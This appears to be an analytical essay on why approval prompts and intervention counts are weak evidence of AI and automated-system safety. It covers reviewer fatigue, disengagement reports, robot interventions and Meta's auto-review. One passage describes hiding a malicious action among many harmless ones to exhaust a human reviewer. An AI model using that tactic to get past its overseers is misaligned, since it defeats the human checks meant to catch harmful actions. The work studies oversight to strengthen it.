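Asking a person to approve more actions can let more dangerous ones through if each prompt uses up some of their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates this by comparing a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second system's reviewer is likely to approve whatever comes next, even though most people would call that system safer.

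Turan's model, which borrows the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), gives the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action as

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of prompts so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th prompt. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

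Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a filter decides which ones need a person's approval. A strict filter asks about everything. A looser one asks about the 40 most suspicious actions, which include nine of the dangerous ones, and a very loose one asks about 10, which include five. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the prompts, the model gives these results:

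| Prompts | Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | Average chance of catching each | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Asking a reviewer to approve all 100 actions stops about three fewer dangerous ones than asking about 40, because the 60 extra prompts include only one more dangerous action and tire the reviewer, who then misses more of the others. Asking about too few is just as bad, because half of the dangerous actions then go ahead without the reviewer seeing them.

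Asking about fewer actions helps only if the filter selects enough of the dangerous ones. If the filter chose its 40 actions at random, they would include about four of the ten dangerous ones, and the reviewer would stop fewer than four. The 40 prompts must include at least six of the ten to beat asking about everything. A company that cuts its prompts without measuring what its filter lets through could easily end up stopping fewer dangerous actions than before.

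Turan ran the model on 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, with a language model as the filter. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action. Showing the reviewer 64% of the actions worked best, and 42% of the dangerous ones then got through.

An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions against a system that required approval for 88% of routine actions. A system that required approval for 26% became vulnerable only after about 100 harmless actions.

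All of these results follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to real people. Yan's experiment is a small test of whether fewer prompts help. People who were asked about all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the task. Others had an AI reviewer that handled eight safe actions and asked them about the remaining ten, including those seven. They blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts had no visible benefit. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and with a capacity of 25, Turan's model would also predict no difference.

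Turan acknowledges that the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is harder to defend. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions at the start. If a reviewer catches 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, asking about all 100 actions would stop about 1.1 of the 10 dangerous ones, and asking about 40 would stop about 1.5. Asking about fewer actions still works better, but more than eight dangerous ones get through in both cases.

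Reducing the number of prompts would help more if each one also gave the history and consequence of the action. If people then refused 76% of the bad actions they were shown, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, they would stop about seven of the ten bad actions. At 33 seconds each, the 40 prompts would take about 22 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for 100 conventional prompts at 16 seconds each. This estimate is probably optimistic, because half of the requests in that experiment were bad and nobody had to judge more than twelve.

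## What an intervention count records

Anthropic could measure how often its testers caught a dangerous command because it had planted the command itself. Most companies know only how many times somebody stepped in. The meaning of that count depends on which events the company counts and what it divides them by, although the count is easy to collect and looks like a measure of quality.

### Five events and their denominators

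An intervention log may contain any of five kinds of event.

| Event | What the operator does | Usual denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | refuses a component or action before it takes effect | requests or components submitted |
| Override | replaces a component's setting or decision with their own | components, decisions or hours of running |
| Interruption | stops a component partway through a task | tasks or turns |
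| Takeover | assumes continuous control of the machine | hours or miles |
| Revert | undoes a change that has already gone live | deployments |

The categories of intervention overlap, since a driver who takes the wheel also overrides the car's steering. But adding them together makes little sense, because a rejection prevents a component from affecting users, while a revert happens after it has affected them.

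The choice of denominator can greatly change the result. Suppose a plant runs ten control policies around the clock for 30 days each, and operators override them 12 times. One policy accounts for nine of the overrides, and three others account for one each. Operators have overridden 40% of the policies, or intervened once every 600 hours of policy operation. If each policy adjusts the settings once a minute, they have overridden about 0.003% of the adjustments. All three figures are correct. The last makes the policies look most reliable, but an engineer who wants to know whether the generating program needs repair should start with the first.

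Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that what a rate measures depends on its denominator. A system that runs for longer or does harder work gives people more reasons to step in, so a raw count partly measures how much the company uses it. They add that the conditions of use are also part of the claim. The absence of overrides on a simple profile does not show that a policy can run a difficult one.

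The ideal denominator for an intervention rate would be the number of times something was wrong and the operator could have seen it and acted, but nobody has that number in ordinary operation. Approval prompts come closer than running hours, because each prompt at least requires a decision, whereas running hours include time when nobody was looking at the screen. If operators in the example watched the policies for two hours in every 24, one override per 600 running hours would be one per 50 hours of watching.

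The count also includes both correct and incorrect interventions. In the hypothetical plant with 1,000 components, 30 of the 49 interventions were correct, but the count would still be 49 if only 5 had been correct.

An intervention count leaves out faults that nobody noticed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists the rate at which AI-introduced errors escape human review as one of the unknowns about AI companies' own research.

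Other faults are missing from the count because people dealt with them informally. An operator who has learned that a policy performs badly at high speed may run the line more slowly. A programmer may repair a bad machine-written change in the next pull request instead of reverting it. Meta's figure of 0.92% includes patches as well as reverts, so it should include some of these repairs, but a log that only records presses of an override button would miss both the slowdown and the repair. The count can also be too high, because an operator who presses the button three times in ten minutes over one fault may add three to it.

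### Liveline's operator-trust score

Liveline's score for control policies, 0.3 R + 0.2 C − 0.5 |Δ|, gives half its weight to staying close to the settings operators already use. Gu and colleagues set the weights by searching possible values at one plant, using labels for whether operators had accepted a policy, and then kept them fixed. The score therefore partly predicts whether an operator will object.

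Suppose two candidate policies earn the same reward R, but one raises the stability index C from 3.4 to 3.9, which adds 0.1 to its score. If its settings are also 0.2 further from the observed ones, on whatever scale the company uses for Δ, it loses 0.1 and the candidates tie. Choosing policies this way partly builds in a low override rate, because the selection has already removed many of the policies that would have surprised the operators.

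The stability index is typically above 3, so if Δ is usually a small fraction, the penalty may rarely decide the outcome, even with half the weight. The published formula also averages the differences before taking the absolute value. A policy that runs a barrel five degrees hotter than usual half the time and five degrees cooler the other half would therefore have an average gap of zero, though an operator might find it alarming.

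Liveline tested the penalty by switching it off at one plant for six months. Operators then overrode 23% of the deployed policies, all of which had met the thresholds for accuracy and stability. Gu and colleagues take this to confirm that a score must include trust for operators to accept the policies.

The test covered only 15 policies, and 23% doesn't correspond to a whole number of them, since three overridden policies would be 20% and four would be 27%. Three out of 13 would be 23%, so perhaps two of the 15 never went live, but the paper doesn't explain the figure. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48% for three out of 15 and from about 8% to 55% for four, so the true rate at that plant could be negligible or about half.

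The paper also gives no override rate with the penalty on. If that rate is 2%, the penalty makes a large difference, and if it is 20%, the penalty makes almost none. Without that figure, the test shows that operators sometimes reject policies that pass every automated check, but not that the penalty prevents these rejections.

The count also doesn't establish why operators rejected the policies. Gu and colleagues attribute the overrides to a lack of trust, and another of their examples fits this explanation. In an early deployment, a policy's settings went beyond the range operators were comfortable with, and the PID controller took over without interrupting production. But the operators may also have noticed a real fault that the backtest did not cover, such as a motor straining. The 23% could therefore consist largely of good policies that looked strange or of bad ones that did well in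 the backtest. Deciding between these explanations would require data on how the product turned out before and after each override, which the paper doesn't provide.

The penalty has a decent engineering justification regardless of trust. Liveline's digital twin learned from recorded production, so it is probably least reliable for settings that the plant has rarely used. The penalty keeps a policy close to familiar settings, where the twin's predictions are useful. But it also preserves the operators' bad habits. If a plant has always run its barrels too hot, a policy that does the same incurs no penalty, and the operators who chose that temperature are unlikely to override it.

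### Why auto-approvals and interruptions rise together

Whether Claude Code users intervene more or less as they gain experience depends on the measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

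The auto-approval figure is a share of sessions and the interruption figure is a share of turns, so they cannot be added together. Interrupting the agent is also a substitute for refusing an action. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can steer the agent by refusing one, but someone who has turned on auto-approval has to interrupt it.

This substitution could account for the whole increase. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns in sessions where they approve each action and 21% in sessions where they don't, and that both kinds of session contain the same number of turns. If auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40% of the total, interruptions go from 5% to 9% of turns, even though nobody has changed how closely they watch in either mode. The real rates are probably less extreme, but the overall rate can still rise without users watching more closely.

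Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, because a person can hardly interrupt an agent they are ignoring. However, the company acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the average newcomer from the start.

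Many interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and those supplying context may have been repairing their own instructions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the requirements. A company that counted every interruption as a caught fault would greatly overestimate both its agent's fault rate and its users' vigilance.

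The agent's own behaviour also affects the count. Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. If a well-timed question makes an interruption unnecessary, interruptions could fall because the agent has become better at asking, even if its work has not improved.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The rate among experienced users rose, but that rate is measured per turn, and shorter sessions could lower the number of interventions per session even as the rate per turn rises. For example, 5.4 interventions in a session of 60 turns are 9% of turns, while 3.3 in a session of 30 turns are 11%.

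The internal figure is more informative than a falling count alone because it comes with a separate measure of results. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and the doubling applies only to the hardest tasks.

### California's disengagement reports

The longest public record of interventions comes from self-driving cars. Since 2014, California has required companies that test these cars on public roads to report their *disengagements* each year, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). A disengagement happened when the self-driving technology detected a failure and switched off, or when safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Companies also reported their test mileage and the circumstances of each event.

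*Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule did not clearly define "immediate" control or "safe operation", and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concludes that the requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform reports. Some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A company that reported every doubtful case would therefore look worse than one that left them out, even if their cars drove identically.

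The DMV warned that the disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies, which chose their own cars, routes and testing strategies. News outlets ranked the companies anyway. In the 2018 reports, according to Digital Trends, Apple's cars went 1.1 miles per disengagement, GM Cruise's about 5,205 and Waymo's 11,017. Differences in driving ability are unlikely to explain all of the ten-thousand-fold gap between Apple and Waymo.

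Total mileage was of limited help in interpreting disengagement counts. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argues that a reader could not tell whether a vehicle's five disengagements came within 10 miles or 10,000. A company's annual average doesn't show this, or whether the miles were driven on an empty highway or in a crowded city centre.

Even one company's figures were hard to compare over time. In the first half of 2019, Cruise reported 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles, or one every 7,635. In the second half it reported 25 in 502,755 miles, or one every 20,110. VentureBeat reports that Cruise attributed the improvement to upgrades and revamped testing procedures, so nobody outside the company could tell how much better the cars had become. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that disengagements can become rarer just because drivers trust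 the car more, so a drop caused by growing complacency would look the same in the annual figures as one caused by better software.

Incentives made this worse. Once journalists count takeovers against a company, it has a reason to prefer drivers who wait longer before taking the wheel, which defeats the purpose of a safety driver. The companies also disliked the measure. The law firm Fenwick quotes Waymo's complaint that it "does not provide relevant insights" into the company's technology. Companies have an obvious interest in discrediting a number that makes them look bad, but the researchers largely agree with them on this point.

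The reports also left out a growing share of driving, because companies did not have to report disengagements in services that ran under a deployment permit. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the last reporting year, nearly half of them with no driver on board. By September 2025, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in the state, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When driverless cars stopped in traffic and could not continue, the DMV often learned of it only from social media and the news.

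California has dropped disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April 2026, and they take effect in stages. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

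Companies must instead report occasions when a test driver took over because of a *system failure*, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report total mileage and driverless cars that got stuck in a traffic lane, whether in testing or commercial service. During testing, they must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. Crash reports now cover every type of permit.

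This is a clear improvement in some respects. The mileage requirement supplies a denominator for commercial driving, and the braking rule uses measured speeds instead of someone's opinion about whether a takeover was necessary. But the new takeover category still depends on judgment. Suppose a car's sensors and software work as designed, but the car misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver grabs the wheel in time. The company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, although a regulator would want to know about this kind of takeover. If the driver acts before the car brakes hard, the braking rule won't cover it either.

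Crashes matter more to people than takeovers do, but serious crashes are so rare that, according to Lin and colleagues, demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. They consider studies that compare crashes per mile with human drivers' rates to be stronger evidence, and cite one covering 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo cars carrying only passengers. Waymo took part in that analysis because the company that runs the cars usually has the best mileage data, but that company also has an interest in the result.

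### Robots that call for help

Robotics researchers often treat a falling intervention rate as a sign that a robot has learned its task. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms to pour marbles, hang mugs, put a mango in a drawer and fold towels. People corrected the robots when they went wrong, and the corrections became training data for the next version. After two rounds of retraining, the intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier method.

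Under Sirius, a person watches each robot the whole time. ARMADA uses a detector that compares the robot's current attempt with recorded human demonstrations and calls for a person when the two differ too much. ARMADA's intervention rate therefore depends on the detector as well as the robot. In one set of tests on mug hanging, the detector gave a warning in 78% of failed attempts and no warning in 82% of successful ones. For the marbles task, the figures were 98% and 91%. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce interventions on either task without improving the robot's performance.

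ARMADA also began with a higher intervention rate than Sirius. When an attempt fails badly, for example by tipping over a cup of marbles, ARMADA's robot returns to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. This extra help raised the initial rate, so the rate could fall further.

Yu and colleagues recorded whether each robot completed its task within a time limit, as well as the intervention rate. The average success rate rose by 25.9%, more than four times the gain under Sirius, so it is reasonable to believe that the robots needed less help because they had improved. A factory can similarly measure its parts. Without such a measurement, a fall in overrides could come from a less sensitive alarm or a less attentive operator.

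### Overriding correct outputs

To judge whether an override was right, someone has to know what would have happened without it, and the override usually makes that impossible to observe. Suppose a grocery's ordering program suggests 40 crates of strawberries and the manager orders 60. If the shop sells 45, the program's figure was closer. If the manager orders 30 and sells them all, nobody learns whether the other 10 would have sold. A doctor who rejects a program's advice to operate has the same difficulty, since the patient's later health shows only the result of not operating.

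Fortune (2016) reports that test drivers for Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, took control for safety reasons 69 times in one reporting period. Engineers simulated each event to see what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. The car would have touched another object in 13 cases, and the software would have been at fault in 10 of those.

The other 56 takeovers, or 81%, prevented no contact, according to the simulator. They weren't necessarily mistakes, because a car can make a dangerous turn without hitting anything, and a driver with a second to decide is right to act on a reasonable suspicion. The simulator also belonged to Google, and its results depended on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved. Even so, the example shows that a takeover count can greatly overestimate the number of collisions drivers prevented.

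Experiments such as those with physicians and West Point cadets avoid the problem because the researchers know the right answers and can count how often people reject correct advice. People sometimes have good reasons to reject correct advice, but an override log would mix those rejections with the ones that caught real errors.

When faults are rare, most logged interventions can be rejections of correct outputs. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with the conventional prompt refused 45% of an agent's bad requests and 8% of its legitimate ones. Half of the requests were bad, so only about 15% of refusals were mistaken. If the volunteers had refused at the same rates when just 5% of requests were bad, about 77% of their refusals would have been mistaken. With the fuller prompt, which showed each action's history and consequence, the share would have been about 78%, because people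 refused more requests of both kinds.

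## Whether few interventions show that components are correct

Mistaken overrides make components look worse than they are, and missed faults make them look better. Companies such as Meta and Liveline still treat a low count as a sign of quality. They go from a count they have to a fault rate they don't have, and this step needs five premises:

1. Operators looked at the components, or at what the components were doing.
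2. They would have noticed a fault.
3. Having noticed a fault, they would have intervened.
4. The log would have recorded the intervention.
5. The conditions that expose faults occurred while the components were in use.

If all five are true, few interventions do mean few faults. But any of them can be false without the log looking any different.

### Objections and replies

Code review records make it hard to assume that people looked at the components. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of agent pull requests, and AWS says that nobody actively watches most of its deployments. Operators don't need to watch for crashes, because an alarm or a customer complaint will alert them. A defender of the argument can say the same of any serious fault, but the number of interventions then depends on how many kinds of fault the alarms and complaints cover, and the policy that slowly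 degraded the plastic on line 4 set off no alarm.

Operators may miss a fault even when they look at it. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on the screen and refused it 13.6% of the time. Real operators should do better, at least on faults they have the information to recognise, because they know their process and have a stake in the outcome, as did the child-welfare workers who caught wrong risk scores. But that doesn't justify assuming they will catch every fault.

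Software can direct a reviewer's attention, but not reliably. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) tested a Meta model that highlights the riskiest parts of a change. In 54% of cases, highlighting two blocks of code, about 26% of the changed lines, was enough to cover the lines that had caused a real outage. A reviewer who read only the highlighted code would miss the cause in the other 46%.

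An operator who notices a fault may still not intervene, because stopping the line is expensive or a manager complained about the last stop. This is less likely where switching to the fallback costs little, as with Liveline's PID controller.

The premise that interventions are recorded is probably the easiest to make true. Informal repairs are missing from the log, but software companies keep a full history of their code and can search it for these repairs. They must still trace each problem to the right change. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta's engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that they can blame the wrong change when several go live close together.

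When a fault shows only in live use, even the most careful operator cannot control whether the component has met the conditions that reveal it. For example, a control policy that mishandles a cold start does no damage until somebody starts the line cold. A fault that has not shown yet may still show later, although there is some merit in the usual replies that a component that has run for months has met most of the conditions that matter, and that a fault that never shows does no harm.

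### What two interventions imply

The catch rate d is the chance that a faulty component leads to a recorded intervention, so it depends on all five premises. Suppose 90% of faults meet the conditions that expose them, and operators look at 70% of those, notice 60% of the faults they look at, act on 90% of the faults they notice, and record 90% of their actions. The catch rate is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 31%, even though every step succeeds at least 60% of the time.

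If a company deploys N components with fault rate q, and its operators have catch rate d and false-stop rate f, then

expected interventions = N(qd + (1 − q)f)

The term qd is the share of components that are faulty and stopped, and (1 − q)f is the share that are sound and stopped. For the hypothetical plant with 1,000 components, this gives 1,000 × (0.03 + 0.019) = 49 interventions.

A company with an intervention log knows N and the number of interventions, but has to work out q without knowing d or f. Suppose it has deployed 500 components and recorded two interventions. Assume also, for simplicity, that operators never stop a sound component, so f = 0. The estimated number of faulty components is then 2 ÷ d.

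A catch rate of 90% implies about 2 faulty components. A rate of 13.6%, which the testers had in Anthropic's experiment, implies about 15, and 5%, roughly their rate late in a session, implies 40. The same log is therefore consistent with a fault rate of 0.4% or 8%, depending on the catch rate, which the log doesn't record.

With only two events, chance widens the range further. The 95% confidence interval for the fault rate is about 0.05% to 1.6% if the catch rate is 90%, and about 1% to 29% if it is 5%.

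False stops can push the estimate the other way. If operators stop 0.4% of sound components, the company should expect two interventions in 500 components even if all of them are sound. An engineer could investigate the two interventions to find out whether those components were faulty, but would learn nothing about the 498 that nobody stopped.

Systems that are about equally accurate can also need quite different amounts of human involvement. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits with known answers, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

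The difference probably comes from how well each system's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, since a system that is reliably less confident when it is wrong can send fewer cases to a clinician. A hospital that ranked the two systems by how often a clinician had to step in would conclude that Sonnet 5 was clearly more accurate, when the two were almost equally accurate. Chatrath and colleagues could avoid this mistake because they had the correct answers and tested each review policy on cases they had not used to choose it.

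### When nobody intervenes

An empty log can still put a limit on the fault rate. If operators never stop sound components, the chance that a given component leads to no intervention is 1 − qd, and the chance that N independent components all lead to none is (1 − qd)^N. The 95% upper bound is the fault rate at which an empty log would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − qd)^N = 0.05

When qd is small, the left side is close to e^(−Nqd). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

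q ≈ 3 ÷ (Nd)

When d = 1, the bound is known in statistics as the rule of three. Halving the catch rate d doubles the bound, as does halving the number of deployments N.

Another way to interpret an empty log is to compare its probability under two hypotheses. Assuming no false stops, an empty log is certain if no components are faulty. If 5% are faulty, its probability over 100 deployments is (1 − 0.05d)^100, where d is the probability that the overseer stops a faulty component. 1 divided by that probability measures how strongly the empty log supports "no faults" over "5% faulty".

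| Catch rate | Upper bound on the fault rate after no interventions in 500 deployments | Odds in favour of "no faults" over "5% faulty" after none in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 169 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.7% | 100 to 1 |
| 13.6% | 4.4% | 2 to 1 |
| 5% | 12% | 1.3 to 1 |

A manager who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should be about 99% sure of "no faults" after the empty log if the catch rate is 90%, but only about 56% sure if it is 5%. With a 5% catch rate, the manager has learned almost nothing from 100 deployments.

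More deployments would lower the bound, but slowly if operators catch few faults. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 deployments without an intervention if operators catch every fault, and 6,000 if they catch 5% of them. At the higher estimate of Liveline's output, about 49 components a week, 300 deployments take six weeks and 6,000 take more than two years. At the lower estimate of five a week, they take over a year and 23 years, and the company will have changed the program that makes the components long before 23 years have passed.

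These calculations leave out false stops. The upper bound still holds when they are included, because false stops only make an empty log less likely at any fault rate. They do change the odds, which then depend on the difference d − f, which was also used to measure whether a review was meaningful. If a reviewer refuses components at random, the odds are exactly 1 to 1.

An empty log is also evidence about the operator. With a false-stop rate of 2%, the operator in the hypothetical plant would make about ten false stops in 500 sound components, and the chance of making none is about 1 in 24,000. An empty log over 500 components suggests a false-stop rate below about 0.6%, and an equally skilled operator that reluctant to intervene would catch at most about 42% of faults. An empty log is therefore a reason to suspect that the operator is too reluctant or isn't looking, unless faults on that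 line are unusually easy to recognise.

The calculations also assume that components are independent. A program that writes 500 code changes from the same instructions may put the same mistake in all of them, and a reviewer who doesn't recognise the mistake will pass all 500. The company has then tested its reviewer on only one fault, so the bound of 3 ÷ (Nd) is far too optimistic.

### Faults that pass the tests

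If a company put its operators' catch rate on typical faults into the formula, the result would probably be too reassuring, because automated tests remove many of the faults that people would find easily.

Suppose a program generates 1,000 control policies, of which 100 are faulty. Eighty have crude faults, such as a barrel temperature outside the permitted range, and 20 have subtle ones, such as slow overheating at one line speed. The tests reject 95% of the crude faults and 25% of the subtle ones, which leaves 4 crude and 15 subtle. Operators catch 90% of crude faults and 10% of subtle ones.

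Without the tests, these operators would have caught 74 of the 100 faulty policies. With the tests, they catch about 5 of the 19 that remain. Their catch rate drops from 74% to 27%, although they are as skilled and attentive as before. The tests make the plant much safer, but a manager who divided the five interventions by the old 74% would estimate about 7 remaining faulty policies instead of 19.

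This drop is in addition to the low-prevalence effect. It will be largest when the person and the tests use the same information, for example when a reviewer reads only a backtest score or an operator watches the same sensor readings as the alarm software.

The drop can disappear if the person has other information. An operator might smell scorched plastic that no sensor detects, and a customer-support engineer might hear about a wrong price that no test checked. Some of the faults that get past automated checks will be obvious to such people, so a company can't assume that all of them are hard to see. It would have to find out which faults get through and who could notice them.

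### An update that worked for three months

In November 2026, Microsoft had an outage that shows how long a fault can go unnoticed before the right conditions trigger it. The company says that AI agents were not involved, but faults in AI-generated code can go unnoticed in the same way.

In July, Microsoft installed a Windows update on its network gateway servers, which connect users to its email service, Exchange Online, and many other services. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide without problems for more than three months. On 12 November the servers began to lock up, and within two hours more than 80% of them had stopped responding. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

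Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the update's failure to a latent defect that three simultaneous conditions exposed. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meetings service Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. The report describes this combination as within normal operating limits, so the update failed without any unusual event.

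Such combinations of conditions can be much rarer than the individual conditions. If each of three independent conditions occurs on one day in ten, all three coincide on one day in 1,000, and a record of 100 days without a failure has only about a 10% chance of including such a day. Adding servers doesn't help much, because the same combination must occur before any of them fails. Microsoft's fleet could run for a huge number of server-hours between July and November without testing the update under the conditions that broke it.

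Microsoft's tests missed the fault partly because the company usually tests updates on older and weaker machines to find the weakest link, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). This fault was more destructive on newer hardware with more processing power. The laboratory traffic also didn't match real traffic. Microsoft tries changes on small parts of its live network first, but that would have revealed the fault only if the conditions that triggered it had occurred there during the trial.

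The outage is also relevant to whether operators would notice a fault. Scattered servers failed for about 15 hours before Microsoft realised it had a larger problem, and engineers then spent another 15 hours finding the cause and starting to install a fix. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats while struggling to maintain a shared understanding of what was happening. These specialists were looking for a fault that had already taken down most of the servers, whereas an operator who had glanced at the update in September would have had much less evidence of a fault.

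The faulty update was also harder to undo because it was months old. Engineers tried rolling back recent updates, which had no effect, and eventually wrote a new update to restore the earlier code. Microsoft's automatic recovery made things worse by moving traffic from failed servers to healthy ones, which then failed too.

A clean record over three months of normal use is decent evidence that the update worked under the conditions of those months, and most updates with such a record probably have no serious fault. But it is a mistake to extend that conclusion to conditions the record doesn't include. A factory can make the same mistake if it installs a policy in spring and treats an uneventful June as evidence of how the policy will behave in a cold January.

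The statement that the outage was unrelated to AI comes from Microsoft itself. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes the company as saying on 13 November, before it had finished its investigation, that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Reuters reported the same position on 24 November, after the final report had come out.

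### How Meta uses a clean record

Meta's release process uses the argument that few interventions show that components are correct. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), Meta's system for approving lower-risk code changes, has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase.

Many of these changes come from an AI tool called RACER, which works from *runbooks*. A runbook is a stored set of instructions for one kind of change, such as deleting unused code. A runbook's changes can skip human review only if its record over the previous 60 days shows no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers, and a minimum number of accepted changes.

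The record only makes a runbook eligible for the process. Each change must then satisfy fixed rules, such as not touching code that affects financial reporting, and have a low enough score from a model that predicts the risk of an incident. Trusted runbooks can use RADAR for the safest 50% of changes by that score, while other AI sources are limited to the safest 20%. A language model then reads the change and must rate its confidence that everything in it is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Approved changes wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them.

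Changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. RADAR takes only changes that looked safe to begin with, so these figures don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues say that Meta did not assign changes at random and that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

Selection alone could produce a ratio of this size. According to Liu and colleagues, about two in every thousand changes at Meta cause an outage. Suppose half of all changes have a 0.008% chance of causing one and the other half have a 0.392% chance, which averages 0.2%. A system that identified the safer half and released it without review would have about a fiftieth of the incident rate of the other changes, even though it had not made any of them safer.

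It is unclear whether Meta's filters separate changes that well. Liu and colleagues report that the 10% of changes the model scores as riskiest cause over 40% of outages. Those changes therefore cause outages at more than six times the rate of the remaining 90%. Reaching a factor of 50 would take much more sorting, but RADAR can use the fixed rules, the language model and the runbook's history for this.

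As RADAR handles more of the safe changes, the changes left for people also become riskier on average, so their incident rate rises even if reviewers do exactly the same work. A wider gap between the two groups could therefore mean only that RADAR had taken over more of the safe changes.

The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Adams and colleagues give the revert and incident rates as shares of the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR put only 62% of these into the codebase. If the rest never went live, they could not have caused an incident. Dividing by the 331,720 changes that RADAR released would then make its revert rate about half that of other changes instead of a third, and its incident rate about a thirty-first instead of a fiftieth. Some of the remaining changes probably went live after human review, so the true correction may be smaller.

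Meta also relaxed the threshold for the risk score, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that this did not make releases less safe. But they report the same two ratios only for the whole rollout, so an increase in incidents after Meta relaxed the threshold could be hidden in the total.

A better case for RADAR does not depend on comparing it with human reviewers. If other changes cause incidents at about the rate Liu and colleagues give, a fiftieth of that rate is one incident per 25,000 changes. Reviewing that many changes at ten minutes each would take one person more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years, for a chance to prevent one incident. Meta could reasonably decide that its reviewers' time is better used elsewhere, even if all of RADAR's success is due to selection. This argument covers only faults serious enough to count as incidents,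 and it would be weaker if people were good at catching smaller ones.

A footnote in the paper by Adams and colleagues says that experts went through all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This most likely means that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though it could mean only that none did. If the first reading is right, Meta loses little by removing the reviewers. But that reading also undermines part of the 60-day test, because if reviewers can't catch the faults that cause incidents, a low rejection rate is no evidence that those faults are absent.

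### The record after the reviewers leave

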